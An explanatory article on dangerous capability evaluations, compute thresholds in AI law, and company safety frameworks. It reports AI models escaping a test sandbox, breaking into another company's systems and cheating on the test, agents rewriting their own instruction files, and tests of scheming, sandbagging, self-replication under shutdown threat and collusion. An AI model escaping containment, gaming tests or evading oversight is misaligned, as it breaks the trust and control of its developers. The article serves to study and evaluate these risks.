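# Dangerous capability evaluation: why AI risk is assessed by capability rather than by model

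## Capabilities, models and threat models: the basic terms

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how much an AI model can do, when testers push it to its best performance, in a field where its help might lead to severe harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. There are separate sets of tests for breaking into computer systems, biological weapons, manipulating people and working unsupervised. The result is usually a finding about a particular skill rather than a verdict on the model as a whole.

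A general-purpose model, such as one used in a chat assistant, can write code, explain how a virus enters a cell, argue either side of a political question and work for hours on a long computer task. Someone who asks whether it is dangerous may mean whether it could find a flaw in a bank's software, which is a question about skill, or whether it would look for one without being told to. A police officer would probably want to know how many people intend to rob banks this way, and how much better the model would make them at it. The company that runs the model might reply that its filters would catch the request. The answer to any one of these questions can be yes even if the rest are no, and most of the field's vocabulary is used to distinguish them.

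### Capability, risk and the model itself

A model is a program whose numerical parameters were learned from data. People rarely use a model on its own, because developers build it into a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts, defines a system as one or more models combined with other components. A chatbot, for example, combines a model with a chat window and content filters, and the same model may also run a coding tool and a tutoring app. The European Union's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose model as one that performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream systems.

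The AI Act and Bengio and colleagues' glossary both define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A capability is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions, regardless of how likely or severe any resulting harm is. For example, a model might be able to write a working attack on a known software flaw, given a command line and an hour. That model may pose almost no risk while it is on a locked server that nobody can reach.

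Measurement researchers use a stricter definition. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent property that explains and predicts success across many tasks. Testers can't observe it directly, so they have to infer it. The simplest mathematical version gives the model a level θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the probability of success at 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). The model succeeds half the time when θ equals b, and more often as θ rises above b. A test score is therefore only evidence about θ, and it is poor evidence if the test is made up of very easy or very hard tasks.

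Propensity is how inclined a model is to do something, as opposed to whether it can. A model that could write the attack but never does so unasked has the capability but lacks the propensity. In the mathematical treatment, more capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity can have an ideal range, with failure on either side. An agent with too little risk aversion, for example, is reckless, and one with too much gets nothing done. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore scores models from −3 to +3 on such traits and marks the ideal interval for each task.

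A capability is what a model can do at its best, so evaluators have to draw out its best performance. This is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools, further training or more attempts. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which outside groups added supporting software to a model and got stronger cyber performance from it than tests before release had found. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did too little elicitation.

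Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with a stated baseline, commonly web search. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 25 of another 100 complete it with both a search engine and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of a capability causing harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for ransomware. The safeguard does not remove the capability, so anyone who gets around the filter can still use it in full.

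### From a skill to a harm

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible pathway to harm. Many impressive skills do not meet this criterion. A threat model describes a credible pathway to harm, including the actor, the steps and the damage. For example, a threat model might describe a person with no laboratory training who uses a chatbot's advice to grow and release a pathogen that kills thousands.

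Threat models determine what an evaluation tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, describes the usual sequence. Developers first pick domains, the broad fields of possible harm in which they will test capabilities, such as cyber. They then work with specialists to write detailed scenarios of how the harm might come about, and look for bottlenecks, the steps at which an attacker would currently fail. If the specialists think that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, the evaluation should test whether a novice can complete a laboratory protocol with the model's help, which even a very hard virology quiz would not measure.

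The answer also depends on the actor, which CSIS illustrates with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, including money, expertise, materials and staff. A model adds to the ladder but seldom supplies everything the actor lacks. An ordinary user who learns from a model how uranium is enriched still has no centrifuges, while a state that has centrifuges may need exactly that explanation. A claim such as "this model is dangerous in the nuclear domain" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the actor.

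### Four domains

In the cyber domain, the feared harms are data theft, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until someone pays) and attacks on critical infrastructure, all faster and on a larger scale than human teams could manage. The actors are mostly people, and Bengio and colleagues document that criminal and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The model itself can also be the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as a case in which strong capability and misalignment (behaviour that conflicts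 with what developers and users intended) made each other worse.

A person's intentions matter more in biology than in any other domain. The fear is that someone will deliberately release a pathogen or toxin. A model could give a novice the knowledge they lacked or help a trained scientist work faster. Models can give instructions, work out why an experiment failed, and supply some of the practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab, but they cannot supply the materials. Some experts think the remaining obstacles, such as equipment, regulated substances and difficult procedures, still stop most novices, and this is the main point of dispute about the domain. Developers often group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN.

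Persuasion is harder to define, because influencing people is a normal part of life. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion by honest argument, but they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The feared harms include fraud, the spread of extremist views and a general loss of trust in information. Swindlers and propagandists could cause harm deliberately, but it can also happen without anyone intending it, as when users become dependent on a companion app that its makers tuned for engagement. A model working against its developers could also use persuasion on the people who supervise it.

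Autonomy covers the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, along with skills such as acquiring money and computing power or making copies of oneself. The feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this: the capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity. Because the main threat is the model itself, propensity matters much more here than in biology, where a malicious user can supply the harmful intent. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

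### How the practice began

Until 2023, model evaluation mostly meant measuring things like bias, toxicity and truthfulness. One exception was the work of ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, which had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread and sustain themselves. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) turned these scattered efforts into a programme. The paper had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a number of research institutes.

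Shevlane and colleagues started from the observation that training gives models skills their developers never sought. Much regulation at the time, including the draft of the EU's AI Act, sorted risks by application, so a use counted as high-risk in some settings but not in others. They pointed out that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could do harm even when used in a seemingly low-risk setting, so someone had to examine the model as well as the setting. They considered only extreme harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

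The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post for general readers, sorts such capabilities by whether they could be used to threaten security, exert influence or evade oversight. The paper's list is explicitly incomplete, and what to include is a matter of judgement. It includes long-horizon planning but omits understanding text and browsing the internet as too generic, though nearly any attack would also require them. Companies have since drawn up shorter lists in their own frameworks.

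Shevlane and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of evaluation has lasted better than their list. Capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it has the propensity to. They expected alignment evaluation to be much harder. A model's statement in a test that it does not object to being shut down is little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. For capability testing, the paper's rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment, so testers do not have to predict either. The model need not have every capability required, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system can provide what is missing.

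This approach depends heavily on finding the capabilities, which the authors acknowledged is difficult. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance, so any earlier test would have understated what it could do.

Google was among the first to publish results across several domains at once. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023), on the Gemini 1.0 models, describes the tests as an early warning system and uses Shevlane and colleagues' definition of dangerous capabilities. To test cyber capabilities, the testers gave the models a command line and a range of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The strongest models solved entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with tasks that needed longer exploration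 and planning, and were notably inaccurate at spotting vulnerabilities in source code. In the persuasion and deception tests, a model tried to influence or deceive human participants in one-to-one conversations. It sometimes succeeded, but the overall results were mixed.

The remaining tests found less. Agents built on Gemini were far from completing most tasks related to acquiring resources and improving themselves. Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the infrastructure around them, even when they had an incentive to do so. In the weapons tests, specialists graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, partly by how useful the answers would be to a non-expert. More than 360 closed-ended questions covered chemical hazards. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would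 lead to catastrophic harm, but this was a judgement about the quality of answers. As the report describes them, the weapons tests did not compare people who had the model with people who lacked it, so they did not measure uplift.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) gives the fuller account. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, lists its domains as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and CBRN. Current models are far stronger than the ones Google tested. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

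## Judging a whole model: compute thresholds and model-wide safety levels

Testing a model domain by domain produces a separate finding for each domain, but many of the decisions that follow concern the whole model. A company either releases a model or holds it back. A thief who copies its weights (its numerical parameters) gets all of its capabilities at once. A legislature has to decide which companies a law covers, ideally before they have built anything. A single overall verdict on each model would be convenient, and there are good arguments for seeking one.

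Developers and lawmakers have tried three ways of judging a whole model. A compute threshold sorts models by how much computation was used to train them. A class label assigns each model to one of a few ranked levels, each with matching precautions. A scorecard rates a model in several domains, and the highest rating determines what happens to it.

### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model's main training stage, in which it learns to predict text, engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

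That model would be above the European Union's threshold and below California's. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the stricter class of models "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A provider can challenge that presumption by arguing that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

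The EU also uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The other signs are that the model can generate language, images or video and can competently perform a wide range of tasks (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

California chose a threshold ten times higher than the EU's main one. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This total includes any later fine-tuning, which adapts the model, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition almost word for word, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York's legislators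 had originally added a second test, a training run costing more than $100 million, but the final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

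The 10^26 threshold predates both state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report to the federal government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical conditions. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

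### The case for compute

SB 53's review criteria suggest why legislators like compute thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, taking into account whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets all three criteria fairly well. A company has to plan a large training run and reserve chips for it, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at nearly the same figure. An inspector can compare that figure with the number of chips the company owns and how long they ran.

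Capability findings are much weaker in these respects. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and running the tests takes specialist skill. The findings are also much easier to dispute than a count of operations, because a company and its critics can disagree about whether the elicitation was good enough.

A compute threshold also does not depend on a list of dangers. Every domain-based programme starts from such a list, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described its own as "almost certainly not exhaustive". A model trained with ten times the compute of any earlier one may well have skills that nobody has written a test for, and a compute rule would still bring it under scrutiny. This is probably the best argument for judging the whole model, because designing domain tests more carefully cannot fully solve the problem.

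### How compute and danger come apart

All of this assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable. That is broadly true of models trained with similar methods at about the same time, but the methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute needed a year earlier. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and would drop below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

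A fixed threshold therefore lets through stronger models every year. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 set in late 2023 would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 by late 2026 to cover models with the same capability. That is within a factor of five of the figure the EU uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The rule would then cover many ordinary models, and companies could no longer plan around a stable number. The sixfold figure is one estimate of overall progress, and efficiency in a particular field such as virology might improve faster or slower. Even a much lower rate would only delay these problems.

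One reply is that the threshold was not meant to mark a fixed level of danger. SB 53's stated purpose is to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it, and picking out the biggest training runs might be enough for that. However, recent figures from Anthropic suggest that compute is now a poor way to track the frontier too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan was replying to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had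 typically been too high.

If so, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" in California. The effect on Anthropic may be small, since training even one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and several of a frontier developer's duties apply to the whole company. But the duty to publish a transparency report at release applies only to frontier models, so a very strong model below the threshold would not need one. The European threshold is ten times lower and may still cover these models, although Kaplan also wrote that many of them used considerably less than 10^26.

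The overestimates also weaken the claim that outsiders can check the number, since outside analysts who tried to work out Anthropic's compute mostly got it wrong. A regulator with access to the company's records would do better. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) raised a further worry about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that Kaplan said only "most", so the very strongest Claude models could have used more compute.

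Compute thresholds can miss small specialised models. A model trained on protein or DNA sequences could help someone design a toxin or a pathogen, yet take far less compute to train than a chatbot. Biden's order addressed this with its lower threshold for models trained on biological data. California's law has no equivalent, and its definition of a foundation model requires broad training data and general outputs, so a narrow biological model would probably fall outside the law at any size. Thresholds can also catch harmless models. A weather model could take an enormous amount of compute and threaten nobody, and the EU's guidelines give weather modelling as an example of what is likely to be out of scope. In both cases, the amount of compute is informative only once someone has asked what the model is for, which is a question about domains.

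### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

A model-wide safety level can be based on any evidence about a model, so it need not become outdated the way a compute threshold does. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, publicly committing not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and used the same term for the precautions at each level, so an ASL-3 model would need ASL-3 security. This was attractive because staff, customers and governments could use one label to see both how dangerous a model was and what the company had to do about it.

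A model-wide safety level works only if the capabilities it covers appear together, or at least call for the same precautions when they appear. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows the company moving away from that assumption. One of the original triggers for stricter safeguards was autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, would not require ASL-3 safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing and added a new threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research.

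The same revision redefined "ASL" to refer only to groups of safeguards and no longer to models, so that the company could match safeguards to "specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories". Reaching a capability threshold would trigger stronger protections, which the ASL would specify.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets separate standards for security and deployment, so one model can have two safety levels. If a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use CBRN weapons, it needs both the ASL-3 Security Standard, which guards against theft of the weights, and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by customers. If a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, it needs ASL-3 security and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals, but not the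 ASL-3 Deployment Standard. A model that crossed only the research threshold could therefore be at ASL-3 for security and ASL-2 for deployment.

In March 2025 Anthropic went a step further. It had previously promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. It now dropped that promise, on the ground that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and committed instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. (A full rewrite in 2026 kept ASLs mainly as names for the safeguards on existing models.)

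This evidence comes from one company describing its own rules, and the company gained more freedom by giving up the promise. Still, the problem with the label does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Filtering customers' requests is an obvious way to keep a model from helping with weapons, but it would do little about a model that automates research inside the company.

### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's framework of December 2023 kept the domains separate until the last step. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in each category, both before and after mitigation. The first rating would come from tests on the most dangerous versions OpenAI could produce, including ones specially trained for the misuse in question. The second would come from the same tests on a model with its safeguards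 in place.

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its ratings after mitigation were medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were high or below. If any rating *before* mitigation reached high, the company had to tighten security around the model, because anyone who steals the weights can bypass the other safeguards.

The first two rules amount to taking a maximum, although the framework has no explicit formula for it. If the levels are numbered from 0 for low to 3 for critical, and R is the largest of the four ratings after mitigation, then OpenAI may deploy the model when R ≤ 1 and continue developing it when R ≤ 2. A model rated high for CBRN and low for everything else would have an average rating of 0.5, which looks quite safe, but its maximum is 2, so OpenAI cannot deploy it until safeguards bring the CBRN rating down to medium. Limiting access to trusted users could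 count as such a safeguard. Being harmless in three domains does not offset danger in the fourth. This seems right, because a model's weakness at hacking would not make a pandemic it helped cause any less deadly.

Rating a model by its maximum assumes that "high" means about the same amount of danger in every category. In cybersecurity, a model could reach high by finding valuable flaws in well-defended systems and developing working demonstrations of attacks on them without human help. In persuasion, it had to produce content as effective as a "country-wide change agent". It's hard to say which is worse, or even how to find out, and OpenAI itself called its levels speculative. The maximum also doesn't reflect how risks add up across categories. A model with a medium rating in all four categories gets the same overall rating as a model with one medium and three lows, even though OpenAI acknowledged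 in the framework that the categories are likely to interact.

A scorecard leads to one decision about the whole model, but evaluators still have to test each domain separately to fill it in. It therefore differs less from assessment by capability than it first appears to.

### A common hazard scale

In all of these company schemes, the developer sets the levels and then assesses itself against them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, would have the government set the levels instead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, test the levels against real incidents, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners stationed inside the companies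 would check the safeguards.

The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. In both systems, an outside body defines the hazard, and a facility's category determines the precautions it must take. AI has no such shared scale. The proposal makes a strong case that without one, regulators have nothing to base requirements on, examiners have nothing to enforce, and courts have less to go on when deciding who is liable. OpenAI's "high" and Anthropic's ASL-3, for example, meant different things, and an outsider had to read both policies closely to find out how they differed.

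The analogy is weaker support for giving a model a single level. The hazard from a nuclear facility depends heavily on how much radioactive material it holds, and a biosafety level is a set of laboratory precautions suited to the organisms handled there. A general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent of that quantity or those organisms. The proposed levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a model might have advanced capabilities in one of these areas and minimal ones in another. The agencies could give it three levels, or take the highest of the three as OpenAI did. Either choice would keep the proposal's main benefit, a scale that everyone shares, but examiners would still have to test for each kind of hazard.

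### Compute and general ability as a first filter

Whole-model measures have lasted best as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. None of the compute laws treats crossing the threshold as proof of danger. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists duties to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The threshold determines which providers must do this work, which is divided by type of risk. A code of practice names four types for them to examine.

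American rules have the same two stages. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, to publish a framework that sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which it gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The New York text lists the same kinds of incident. Biden's order asked companies above its compute threshold for test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication, which correspond closely to the four domains of biology, cyber, persuasion and autonomy.

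Compute is an imperfect measure, but its errors matter less when it is used to select models for assessment than when it is used to judge whether they are dangerous. If a threshold selects a harmless model, the developer pays for an unnecessary assessment. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody is then required to assess it. A threshold can miss both efficient frontier models and small biological ones, so a sensible threshold would be low and supplemented by another way to select models. In the EU, the Commission can also designate models. California's definition depends on compute alone, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to it. According to the California law's findings, models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which may require more legislation.

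Anthropic's 2025 policy required comprehensive testing of a new model if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Effective compute multiplies raw compute by gains in efficiency, so three times the operations with methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. Including efficiency corrects for most of what makes a fixed compute threshold go out of date, but it makes the figure much harder for outsiders to verify, since efficiency gains are among the things a company least wants to publish.

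Another option is to filter by general ability directly. METR, the non-profit evaluator that grew out of ARC Evals, has a template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. Under the template, a developer can treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk without extensive testing if three conditions hold. The model must score below a general capability threshold on common benchmarks for question answering, mathematics and programming. It must also score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on easy-to-run tests related to CBRN weapons, cyberoffence and AI research. And the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

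METR's template leaves the thresholds blank for each company to fill in, and lists other scores for reference. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 57.4% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures on which human experts scored 79%. METR recommends setting the pre-hazard thresholds well below the scores of both the human experts and the reference models, because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous skills.

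The reasoning is that a model that does badly at general question-answering, mathematics and programming is unlikely to be good at designing pathogens or attacking networks, unless somebody has trained it specifically for one of those things. The condition about chemical and biological data addresses that exception. A high score on MMLU doesn't indicate which danger, if any, a model poses, so a model that fails any of the three conditions goes on to fuller tests in each domain. For chemical and biological weapons, for example, METR suggests measuring how much the model helps people without technical expertise on safe tasks that stand in for the skills of weapon-making.

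## The argument for judging each capability separately

Developers can use a compute count or a general ability score to help decide which models to examine closely, but they then examine those models one domain at a time. The argument for judging each domain separately has five premises.

Premise 1: Severe harms come about along specific paths, and a model needs a minimal set of capabilities to contribute to each path.

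Premise 2: Models reach dangerous levels in different domains at different times.

Premise 3: Safeguards that work in one domain often do little in another.

Premise 4: Testers can measure a specific capability more directly than they can measure "danger".

Premise 5: Restricting one capability costs users less than restricting the whole model.

Conclusion: Developers and regulators should assess each dangerous capability separately, and match the safeguards to the capabilities a model turns out to have.

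The argument depends heavily on premises 2 and 3. A single test would be enough if models became dangerous in every domain at once, and nobody would need to know which capability a model had if one safeguard worked everywhere. The published evidence for premise 2, however, is weaker than it first looks.

### Premise 1: harms need particular capabilities

Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on this premise. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then define each Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to do so.

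Loss of human control is a simple example. To undermine its developer's control, a model would need to discover relevant details about where it was running, such as who reviews its work, and get around basic oversight. Google calls these abilities situational awareness and stealth. It has set a Tracked Capability Level (its lower kind of threshold) at the point where a model has enough of both that Google can no longer rule out a significant loss of control without extra safeguards. A model without these abilities cannot undermine control in this way, however well it writes code.

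A biological attack involves more steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, divides the path into six stages: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the agent, releasing it and amplifying the effects. Scientific knowledge helps mostly with the first two stages, and troubleshooting failed experiments helps with building. The minimal set of capabilities also depends on the actor. The laboratory draws on expert judgements that troubleshooting help would give significant uplift to novices, skilled individuals and groups of a few dozen researchers, but only moderate uplift to groups of several hundred, presumably because their members can ask colleagues for help.

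A model can support a path to harm only if it has every capability that path requires, so one missing capability is enough to block the path. Google accordingly deems a model that reaches none of its capability levels to pose an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. As with Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, nobody has to predict misuse or misalignment first.

That conclusion depends on the list of paths being complete, and it may not be. Google's own definition covers only "foreseeable" paths, and new ones appear. Moltbook, a discussion site built only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026, and agents on it began rewriting their own instruction files in response to what they read. No list from 2025 could have included this. The Shanghai laboratory had a test ready by mid-February, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues,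 2026), an update of its earlier study. The laboratory gave four models an instruction file that one agent had rewritten during a 48-hour experiment on the site. All four then fell for fewer of 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages, possibly because so many of the site's popular posts were about security.

In this case the new path turned out to be fairly harmless, and the researchers found that out within three weeks. This illustrates the best reply to the objection, which is that a list can grow. Google commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year, watching for incidents after release, and using general benchmarks to notice when a model has become much stronger. But these measures work only if a new path produces small incidents before a large one. Premise 1 supports only the claim that a model lacking the relevant capabilities is safe with respect to the known paths.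 Google's rule for accepting risk goes further, because it relies on the list being complete.

### Premise 2: the domains do not move together

The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 study is relevant here because it tested 18 models from seven developers in seven areas at about the same time. For the areas it could classify, it defined a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable outcome. Models that cross neither line are in the green zone and are suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a model in the red zone would have to be suspended.

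| Area | What the testers examined | Zones in July 2025 | The 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges; exploiting real vulnerabilities | All models green | Newer models, larger attack benchmark |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusing dangerous requests | Most models possibly yellow | Not repeated |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people and of another model | Most models yellow | Newer models, persuading another model |
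| Deception and scheming | Honesty under pressure; underperforming on request | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New tests of dishonesty caused by flawed training data |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Behaving differently when told that nobody is watching | All models green | New tests of agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Copying themselves to keep a service running | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test with a threat of shutdown, on the 2025 models |
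| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned | Not repeated |

No model crossed a red line. The same models were green in cyber and mostly yellow in persuasion, which at first sight is the pattern premise 2 predicts.

The cyber result came from two sets of tests. In the first, each model worked in a command-line environment on 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, with three chances to submit the hidden string. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, 25%, well under the yellow line of 40%. In the second, models attacked real software flaws, some of them hidden among harmless machines or behind a firewall. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the top score, 41.7%, below the yellow line of 50%.

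To test persuasion, the laboratory recruited 8,913 people. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement, such as that disposable plastic products should be banned, on a scale from 1 to 10. They then discussed it with a model for more than five turns and rated their agreement again. The model secretly tried to move them towards the opposite view, and a conversation counted as a success if the rating moved at all in that direction. Success rates ranged from 41.1% for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B to 63.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and the yellow line was at 60%.

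The gap between the two areas depends on where the laboratory drew the lines, which it proposed after seeing the results and partly on the basis of them. If it had put the line for the hacking challenges at 20%, four models would have been yellow: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Every model would have been green with human participants if the persuasion line had been 65%. The study does not show that persuading 60% of people is as alarming as solving 40% of a set of hacking puzzles.

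Another problem with rating most models yellow for persuasion is that the rating depends on an experiment in which they tried to change the opinions of another model, o4-mini. Eight out of ten succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the experiment with people, only one of nine models, Claude 4 Sonnet, crossed the yellow line. The laboratory found that models are easier to persuade than people, with average success rates of 76% and 51%. If the worry is about manipulating the public, the human results, in which most models were green, should count for more.

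In biology, the yellow line reflects refusals as well as capability. The score for hazardous biological knowledge averages four numbers, two of which are rates at which the model refused dangerous requests. Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-7B answered 73.5% of one set of hazardous-knowledge questions correctly, and o4-mini answered 87.7%. But the laboratory's formula puts Qwen deeper in the yellow zone, with a safety score of about 0.35 to o4-mini's 0.49, mostly because Qwen refused far fewer requests. A zone based on this score partly reflects how well the developer trained the model to refuse, so it can't be compared directly with the cyber zones.

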